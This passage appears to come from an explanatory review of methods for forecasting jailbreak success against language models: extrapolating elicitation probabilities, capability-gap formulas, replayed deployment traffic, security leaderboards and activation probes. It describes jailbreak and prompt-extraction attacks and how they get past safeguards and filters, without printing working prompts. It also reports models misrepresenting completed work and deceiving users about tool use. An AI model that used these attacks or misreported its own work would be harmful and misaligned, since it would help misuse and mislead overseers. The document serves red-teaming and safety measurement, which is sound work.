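The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, so its forecasts depend mostly on typical queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

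| Forecast | Line through top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries where the key word is likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of the harmful sentence appearing at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, a factor of about 50. The average error was about 1.3 for tests of 1,000 queries and about 2.0 for tests of 100. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time over all settings, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and in a safety test it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

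When Jones and colleagues averaged the misaligned choices over ten questions, the baseline had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the line (0.06 compared with 0.07), but its error in powers of ten was still larger.

As in Anil and colleagues' experiments, the probability of one fixed answer is only a stand-in for a jailbreak. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those containing the key word. The average forecast error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of 3, when assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest. This experiment is closer to a real jailbreak test, but it went no further than 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the key word and still be wrong or useless.

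None of the experiments approached the number of queries in a real deployment. Forecasts of the highest probability covered up to 90,000 queries, and forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful sentence covered up to 500,000, which the researchers simulated by drawing repeatedly from a smaller set. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to the billions of queries a deployed model may receive, but they have not tested this.

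### Choosing which model writes the test queries

Developers could also use the forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses before release. Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed computing budget who can use either Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write test queries or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku to write 10 to 100 times as many. In 63% of 223 settings, the forecasts correctly predicted which model's queries would produce the higher elicitation probability. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, so that the choice mattered most, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

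### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Estimating the probability of a harmful answer by ordinary sampling takes many samples when such answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the target model, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a success. On five open-weight models, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights.

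Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability went from 0.02% to 45%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request therefore learns little about how the model responds to other wordings.

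They also used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the highest probability among the remaining 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable. But this extrapolates only from about 2,300 queries to 5,400. Each request also had 25 versions, so almost every request appeared on both sides of the split, and the test provides little evidence about how well the method predicts results for new kinds of requests.

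### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in Jones and colleagues' method come from. Part of the error is noise, whose distribution is the same for every model except for its scale. With ten points and the usual way of placing them on the chart, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

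The other parts depend on the model. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the scores curve upwards and the line falls below them. The forecast can also be far too low if the test omits a rare kind of query, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The forecast was too low for all eleven. The behaviour they measured was starting an answer with an offensive word, which is much milder than most jailbreaks. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts produced a forecast for another 2,050 that was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance from one set of instructions, which probably made the queries more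 alike than real users' prompts.

The researchers illustrated the problem of rare prompts with a password game. A system prompt tells the model to keep a password secret, and other prompts try to extract it. About 0.3% of these were adversarial prompts optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts has roughly an 87% chance of containing no adversarial prompts, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If scores on common prompts are unrelated to scores on rare ones, no curve fitted to the common prompts can predict the rare scores.

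Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its behavior fits the forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, whereas correcting the forecasts afterwards cut it less than 6-fold. The training also made the password much harder to extract, but only when it included a safeguard. Without the safeguard, a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a version that lacked it and used a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

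### When real queries differ from the test

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by fitting the line only to the mildest type of prompt in the password game and forecasting the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

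They also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have highest values that are arbitrarily far apart, given enough queries. In the million-query example, suppose that someone publishes a new type of jailbreak after the test, that it makes up one query in 100,000, and that it works half the time. The other queries are unchanged. The million queries now include about ten of the new type, which alone should produce about five harmful answers, compared with a forecast total of 1.3.

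An adaptive attacker creates this kind of shift deliberately. The forecast treats each query as an independent draw, but the attacker uses the model's answers to choose the next query, so the highest elicitation probability can rise much faster than the forecast line. Other people can then copy a query that works, so a query that was one in a million in the test may become common. One could treat each attacker's whole search as a single draw and forecast the best of many searches, but this works only if future attackers search the way the testers did.

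Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast from live traffic after release. This would help with gradual changes but less with sudden ones, since the first few successes could come before the forecast was updated.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce the shift by testing new models on past user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write another. They used the share of bad answers as the forecast for the new model. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving users about tool use, and compared their predictions with the rates after release.

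The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half. Over all 20 misbehaviours, it was no more accurate on average. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

To separate the effect of changes in users' prompts from other errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from before and after its release, keeping everything else the same. The change in conversations accounted for an error of at most about 2.5-fold, and most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the test measured the shift in ChatGPT traffic between two similar models, and a few unusual queries affect the worst case much more than they affect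 average rates.

The simulation also can't find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about one in 200,000 messages in these experiments and recommends separate tests for rarer risks.

Developers now include forecasts of this kind in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimates rates of disallowed content on traffic resembling real use. In the GPT-5.6 card, it predicts that the new model will misrepresent whether it has completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also explains there that it was infeasible to check the previous card's forecasts fairly because the simulation had changed. These forecasts concern average rates, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast the extremes.

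A developer could combine the two approaches by estimating elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and fitting the line to the highest of them. The test queries would then resemble real ones more closely, but old traffic would still not include attacks invented later.

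## Predicting success from the capability gap between attacker and target

The models described so far count an attacker's attempts or describe the prompts, but none measures the attacker's ability. In many automated attacks, a second language model writes the prompts, and researchers can measure its ability with an ordinary benchmark. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the ASR depends on how capable the attacking model is compared with its target.

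The researchers tested more than 600 combinations of 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families. They were first fine-tuned to remove their own refusals, so that a refusal to write attacks would not be mistaken for a lack of capability. The targets were models from the same families and closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All targets had the same protective system prompt.

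Panfilov and colleagues tested each pair with up to four automated attacks. PAIR and TAP revise a prompt in response to the target's answers, PAP relies on persuasion, and Crescendo takes several conversational turns. The attacks used the first 50 requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each, and HarmBench's classifier judged every answer. For each pair, the researchers kept the highest success rate. Even without classifier errors, a rate near 50% on 50 requests has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and taking the highest of several such rates raises the result slightly.

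### From benchmark scores to a success rate

The measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Panfilov and colleagues calculate the capability gap from the logits of the two scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The logit of the ASR is then a straight line in the gap:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

Here b is the logit of the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable, and k is how much the logit rises for each unit of gap. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target. For forecasting, they used the median line (k = 1.73, b = −0.79) over all targets except four unusually robust Llama models.

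They applied this line to human testers, assuming that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap is 2.18 − 1.39 = 0.79. The logit of the ASR is 1.73 × 0.79 − 0.79, or about 0.57, which is a success rate of 64%. Other targets give:

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

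On the median line, the predicted attack success rate falls fastest at a capability gap of 0.46, where it is 50% and the attacker is still ahead. The line has no threshold where the target overtakes the attacker, though the paper describes success as dropping sharply once that happens.

The formula also implies that a model becomes easier to break over time as stronger attackers appear. Against a target that scores 0.80, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds on 9% of requests, one that scores 0.80 on 31%, and one that scores 0.90 on 65%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

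The forecast for humans goes well beyond the data, since the strongest attacker in the experiments scored only about 0.62. The formula uses only the gap, so it treats a human at 0.898 attacking a model at 0.80 the same as a model at 0.62 attacking one at 0.43. That may be wrong, because both models in the second pair are weak.

The predictions also apply only to about 25 attempts per request, and more attempts can apparently make up for a good deal of missing capability. In the Best-of-N experiments by Hughes and colleagues, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 11% to 50%, or by about 2.1 in logits. An attacker would need to raise the capability gap by 1.2 to gain as much, which means more than tripling its odds of answering a benchmark question correctly.

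### Evidence for the attacker's side and the target's side

There is strong evidence that better models make better attackers. An attacker's average attack success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.84 in its results section and above 0.88 in its introduction.

Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuading a model draws on some of the same skills as understanding people, but they don't claim to have shown a causal link. All of the correlations were high, since capable models do better on nearly every test.

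The attacking model in these experiments also graded its own attempts and used the grades as feedback, so a strong attacker might have succeeded because it graded better. To check this, the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the grading model. Stronger graders were better at choosing which single prompt to keep, which raised ASR@1. ASR@25, which counts every prompt the attacker wrote, hardly changed. Capable attackers therefore seem to do better because of the prompts they write.

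The evidence on the target's side is less direct. Researchers who fit a line to one target cannot separate the effect of that target's score from b, just as they cannot isolate S in the three-factor formula with a single model. Such a line shows only that success rises with the attacker's ability. To show that success depends on the gap, they must compare targets. The claim holds only if b is similar for all targets and the target's score has the same coefficient, k, as the attacker's.

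Panfilov and colleagues plotted the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attacker achieved against each target. It fell gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and then fell quickly. A fitted curve explained 83% of the variance after the researchers removed the four Llama models that did not fit. But the more capable targets were mostly newer too, and their developers had probably given them more or better safety training. A comparison of existing models cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

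### Closed models left out of the fit

For each model family, Panfilov and colleagues also combined the lines into one curve and tested it on targets from outside the family. The Qwen2.5 curve did best, closely matching the success rates on reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. This test was harder than most tests of formulas in this field, because the targets came from different companies and were more capable than any model used to fit the curve.

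This test is less strict than it sounds, because the researchers compared several family curves with the new targets and found that the Qwen2.5 curve fit. The Llama 3 curve lies further to the right, so it predicts lower success for the same gap. Someone who had to choose between the two curves before testing the closed models would have had little reason to prefer either. The human forecast uses a different line, a median over nearly all the targets, including closed ones.

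All the held-out targets also outscored every attacker, so the test covers only negative gaps. Where the gap was below −3.5, as with an attacker scoring 0.14 and a target scoring 0.84, no success rate exceeded 20%. The median line predicts a rate of about 0.1% at a gap of −3.5, but a single success in 50 requests is a rate of 2%, so data of this kind can confirm that success is rare but can't test the line's exact estimate.

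### The four early Llama models

The exceptions were Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, even though the formula predicts that such attackers would usually succeed. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to MMLU-Pro being a poor proxy for the strength of safety training. They wanted to measure how much safety training a target had received, such as the computing power used for it, but companies rarely publish that. They used general capability instead because it was available and worked for most recent models. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. MMLU-Pro tests academic knowledge, so it would not detect either difference.

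It is plausible that capability predicts resistance only because developers who build stronger models also tend to give them more thorough safety training. If so, the formula reflects developers' habits, and it will fail for any company that puts much more or much less effort into safety than is usual for a model of that capability.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, supports this view. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variance in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Within six months, the time testers needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which Davies attributes to engineering effort, not greater intelligence. If the testers' ability stayed roughly constant, the gap varied only with the target, and the formula would predict a much closer relationship between benchmark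 scores and resistance. The comparison calls for some caution because leading models differ less in capability than the 29 targets did, and a narrower range of scores lowers R² even when the underlying relationship is the same.

### How new attacks move the curve

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of the four attacks. Stronger attacks had steeper curves that were also shifted to the left, and this shift means that an attacker could succeed against targets further ahead of it in capability. TAP had the highest ASR across the larger gaps. With equal numbers of queries, PAIR and TAP did better overall than PAP and Crescendo, but the order partly reversed on the more robust targets. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the target, as it did in the experiments with the three-factor formula.

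In the median line, the simplest kind of new attack is one that raises b. If it raises b by 2, roughly what the agreeable opening did for GPT-4 in 2023, the predicted ASR against an equally capable target rises from 31% to 77%, and the human attacker's predicted ASR against a target at 0.95 rises from 11% to 47%. A target that started level with the attacker at 0.898 would need a score of about 0.966 to bring the ASR back to 31%, so one new attack could cancel several years of progress in capability.

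The researchers say the forecast holds if today's automated attacks remain representative, and they mention two ways this assumption could fail. Human testers learn from experience and reuse a trick that worked on one request for others, which the four attacks don't do. Someone could also train a weak model specifically to write jailbreaks, making it a much better attacker than its MMLU-Pro score would suggest. So far, models trained to attack one target have often done poorly against newer ones.

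The same problem limits every other formula fitted to attack results. SABER's α, Biroli's barriers and the coefficients of a regression all describe the attacks in the data, and more data on those attacks can't show how large the next improvement will be. If the target model never changes, forecasts based on old attacks will tend to be too low, because attackers can still use the old methods after someone finds a new one, so the best available success rate can't fall. A developer who keeps adding defences can lower that rate.

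Researchers could try to forecast the improvements themselves by recording how much each new attack raised the best known success rate on a fixed set of models, then adding to b a random term with the same spread as those increases. That would at least give realistic error bars, although a few large jumps would probably account for most of the recorded improvement.

### Leading models in July 2026

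If capability were the main protection, the most capable models of 2026 should all be hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard tested four of them in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber misuse. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the same construction succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains. Timm and colleagues found:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
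|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 is the statistical lower bound given in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

Capability can hardly explain differences this large. When successes are rare, a hundredfold difference in cost corresponds very roughly to a hundredfold difference in the odds of success, or 4.6 logits. With k = 1.73, the more resistant model would need a capability lead of 2.7 logits. If the weaker model scored 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, the stronger would have to score almost 0.99, which is a wider gap than we would expect between rival models.

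Among the combinations that experts chose, ten were universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. A general gain in capability should have made Grok 4.5 more resistant in every domain, so an improvement in biology alone looks more like the result of specific work on biological safeguards.

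The comparison with the capability-gap formula is imperfect. Timm and colleagues used fixed constructions and excluded any method that adapts to the target's answers, whereas PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all adapt. They also used no attacking model whose score could go into the formula. FAR.AI also reports a cost, which depends on what each company charges as well as on how often attacks work. The number of universal jailbreaks found at random differed by a factor of 3.5 between Grok and Gemini, and the cost by a factor of 4.8.

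Filters matter most because the tests went through the companies' own services, so a separate classifier that blocked an answer counted as part of the defence. Timm and colleagues connect the best results with more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The leaderboard therefore establishes that Claude Fable 5 has stronger defences than Grok 4.5 as a whole product, but not that its safety training is stronger.

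The counts are probably too low as well. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's automatic judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If these rates applied evenly to all answers, a construction would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. This is an extreme case, because the judges may well miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works clearly, but a count of zero still may not mean that nothing worked.

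One pattern in the results fits a logit formula. Having an expert choose techniques, instead of searching at random, raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These increases differ widely in percentage points but are almost equal in logits, at 3.9 and 3.8. Success rates in the ten combinations of model and domain also ranked in nearly the same order under both kinds of search, with a correlation of 0.93. A better attacker seems to have added about the same amount to both models' logits. But two models are very little evidence, and the expert had only the techniques available to the random search.

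### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI also tested two capable open-weight models, and attacks overcame almost all of their refusals. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in the test, but three different attacks each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and with up to 99.4% under one fixed manipulation.

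For Kimi, the manipulation raised the logit by 10.9, from −5.8 to 5.1. On the median line, an attacker would need an additional 6.3 units of capability gap to achieve this, nearly twice the distance between an attacker at 0.14 and a target at 0.84. Yet the manipulation was the same for every request and did not require an attacker cleverer than the target, so there is no sensible attacker capability to enter in the formula. The ability of the people who devised the manipulation would not be suitable, because anyone who copies it gets the same success rate.

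These results contradict the broader forecast that growing capability will make models hard to jailbreak, because that forecast depends on the four attacks that Panfilov and colleagues studied being representative of what attackers actually use. The curve may still hold for those four attacks, and PAIR or TAP might well do worse against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against the models of 2025. The results also suggest that a low success rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of the rate under attack, since DeepSeek and Kimi would have looked excellent on a test without jailbreaks.

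One of the three DeepSeek attacks dated from the previous DeepSeek model and still succeeded on all requests without any change. Timm and colleagues had expected published jailbreaks to lose their effect as providers patch them, and that may still happen where providers do so. But nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, as Struppek and colleagues point out, so the best known success rate against those copies can only go up.

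### Standings at the end of 2026

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison. It introduced the benchmarking company's Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. It averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not come first, though it would in a ranking by attack success rate, where the over-cautious Llama 2 does well.

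For the same reason, nobody can convert a score on the index into a jailbreak success rate. Two models can have equal scores even if one resists attacks less well, because it can make up the difference on harmless requests. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' services and ran open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker would face, but a gap between an open and a closed model on the index may come from the closed model's classifiers alone.

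Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes success rates for single attempts, which are closer to what the formulas predict. In tests with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, the success rate for getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The odds for Gemini 4 Neon were about four times those for GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons and about twice for biological weapons, whereas a single capability score for each model would predict the same ratio for both.

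Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 comes closest to testing the forecast for human attackers. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Among the 24 ranked models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Comparing these rates with the formula requires converting them to 25 attempts. A rate of 0.3% would give at most 7% after 25 independent attempts, and a rate of 11.4% would give at most 95%. These are upper limits because requests differ in difficulty. The range is so wide that almost any prediction for a human attacker would fall inside it for some model.

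The low average fits the forecast that human testers will find their work harder, but safety training and filters improved over the same period and would have had the same effect. The contest also casts doubt on giving all human attackers a single score of 0.898, because only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. A formula for human attackers would need a measure of individual skill, and results from earlier contests would probably predict that skill better than an academic multiple-choice test.

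## Predicting success from the model's internal activations

A target's benchmark score is only a rough guide to its safety training. Researchers who have the target's weights can look for a better guide in its internal activations as it reads a prompt, before it writes any of the answer.

These internal numbers are the model's activations, and every token has its own list of them after each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some label from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a logistic regression:

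logit p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b.

The x's are the activations, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. The probe has the same form as the three-factor formula, but with thousands of precisely measured terms that have no obvious meaning. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use combinations of activations.

### Detecting attacks and predicting their outcomes

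Researchers use probes for detection (telling jailbreaks or harmful requests from harmless prompts) and for outcome prediction (predicting which jailbreaks will succeed). People often confuse the two. Whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt, but whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on the target model, the sampling settings and the judge.

Jailbreak detection works fairly well on familiar kinds of prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts can be told apart by the activations in a model's early layers, though its data contained no optimised attacks such as GCG. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting cyber misuse, and more than 1% of attacks got past every version.

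A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks when it is allowed only a few false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found this in some cases when it tested four detectors on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. Thresholds set on curated harmless prompts also often failed to keep to the intended false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

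Even a perfect jailbreak detector may not help predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), jailbreak wrappers consistently drew the model's attention towards the wrapper's own words, but by the same amount whether or not the model went on to comply, so this signal identifies wrappers but doesn't help predict ASR.

### Probes trained on successes and failures

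In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes directly on the outcomes of jailbreak attempts. They put 300 harmful requests into 35 attack formats and kept the plain versions, which made 10,800 attempts. They sent these to five open-weight models and used HarmBench's classifier to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The probes' only input was the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

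The researchers balanced the training and test data so that half the attempts were successes and a random guess would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the range over three types of probe: a linear one, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and a small transformer (the architecture that language models use).

| Target | Success rate, all attempts | Probe accuracy, familiar attacks | Average accuracy, unseen attacks |
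|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

On familiar attacks, the activations contain information about what the model will do. But the balanced test makes the probes look more useful than they would be in practice. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B recognised 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 17% of failures. At the actual success rate of 8%, it would flag about 72 successes and 153 failures in 1,000 attempts, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

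Some of the probes' accuracy may also come from detecting which attack was used. On Ministral, one role-play prompt succeeded on more than 90% of requests, while some encodings almost never worked. A probe that detected only the attack format, and nothing about the particular request, would therefore predict success well.

The last column shows the results of testing this by leaving out one of the most successful attacks at a time. Accuracy fell on every target except Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5, it was at or below the level of guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different internal features, but add that universal features could exist in a form their probes can't detect.

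Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a threshold that was wrong for the new attack. The held-out sets seem to contain every request for an attack, not equal numbers of successes and failures, and accuracy depends on the threshold the probe uses to separate the two. A probe could therefore rank the unseen attempts well and still have low accuracy. An AUROC for each held-out attack would distinguish poor ranking from a poor threshold.

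### Editing the activations

A probe may detect something that correlates with jailbreak success but doesn't cause it. To test for causation, Kirch and colleagues changed the activations in a middle layer while the model was running to raise or lower the probe's prediction, then checked whether the model's answers changed. They used 100 plain harmful requests and kept only edits that left the model's score on a general knowledge test almost unchanged.

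Without edits, the five models complied with 21.0% of requests on average. Edits guided by the small neural network raised this to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, depending on their direction. Edits guided by the linear probe raised it to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%. The neural network had predicted outcomes no better than the linear probe, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much edits based on it can change the model's behavior.

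These results are good evidence that the activations influence compliance. They are weaker evidence about how jailbreaks work, because the edited requests had no jailbreak wrapper. An edit can make the model comply through a mechanism that none of the 35 attacks uses.

### Perceived harmfulness and helpfulness

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) had earlier tried to measure the quantities in the verbal theory in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 requests on four chat models and tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model.

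To measure perceived harmfulness, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with similar wording. They averaged the differences in activations between the two versions to get a direction, and scored a prompt as more harmful the closer its activations were to that direction. Successful jailbreaks usually scored lower than the same requests without a jailbreak, though the gap was much smaller on one of the models, MPT 7B.

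Larger drops in perceived harmfulness did not consistently go with higher success rates. The largest drops tended to come from two attacks that hide the request among innocent writing tasks, and on Vicuna 13B these succeeded on 79% and 33% of requests. On Qwen1.5 14B, a malicious-persona prompt lowered perceived harmfulness comparatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks, so we cannot tell from their results whether a larger drop makes an individual attempt more likely to succeed.

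They then tested the other half of the theory, Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, by looking for a rise in helpfulness. They tested only Vicuna 13B. Their measure of helpfulness moved in the opposite direction to harmfulness and refusal, and the researchers say their set-up doesn't allow a definite conclusion.

For each type of jailbreak, they also calculated the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model answered other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On average, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, even for very different attacks. This is compatible with the probes' failure on unseen attacks, because pushing a model hard towards refusal can stop many attacks without revealing which of them would have failed anyway. A random change of the same size also cut the success rate, to between 57% and 71%, so experiments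 of this type need a random control as well as an unedited one.

### A harmfulness score that ranks successes below failures

If a model's activations represent successful jailbreaks as less harmful than plain requests, a detector that relies on this representation could perform worst on the attacks that matter most. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on matched prompts.

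Their score uses the model's attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much the head draws on it. A jailbreak wrapper changes where the request sits in the prompt, so readings from the user's text come from different positions with and without the wrapper. Luo and colleagues therefore inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed position before the user's text and recorded how much weight each of 20 heads gave them when the model processed the prompt's last token. A set of decision trees turned the 20 weights into a score between 0 and 1.

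They trained the inserted tokens and the decision trees on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and then froze everything. On held-out BeaverTails prompts, the score separated harmful from safe with an AUROC of 0.985, which is excellent by the usual standard.

The audit used 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, each both plain and inside one of five wrappers. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered all 400 prompts without the inserted tokens, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

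| Measure | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against harmless | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, success against failure | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The AUROC of 0.220 is based on 27 successes and 73 failures, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.109 to 0.343, is well below chance. The figure for plain requests is based on only five successes, but it suggests that the wrappers did not cause the reversal.

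The same score can have a high AUROC for detecting harmful intent and a low AUROC for predicting which attacks succeed. Suppose that harmless prompts score around 0.2, successful attacks around 0.5 and failed attacks around 0.9. The AUROC for harmful intent is then 1, because every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt. But successful attacks all score lower than failed ones, so the AUROC for outcomes is 0.

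One would expect this ordering if the target's refusals depend on roughly the same internal signal that the score measures. A strong signal would make the model refuse, so attacks would succeed on prompts where the signal is weak, and those prompts also get low scores.

#### What a filter would block

Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and only 4 of the 27 successful ones. The filter still stopped 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts. But because most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway, the success rate among the remaining attacks rose from 27% to 35%.

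Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.78 on these attacks. The reversed score would not work as a filter, because harmless prompts have the lowest original scores and would be blocked first. It might help rank prompts already known to be attacks, but only on targets where the reversal holds.

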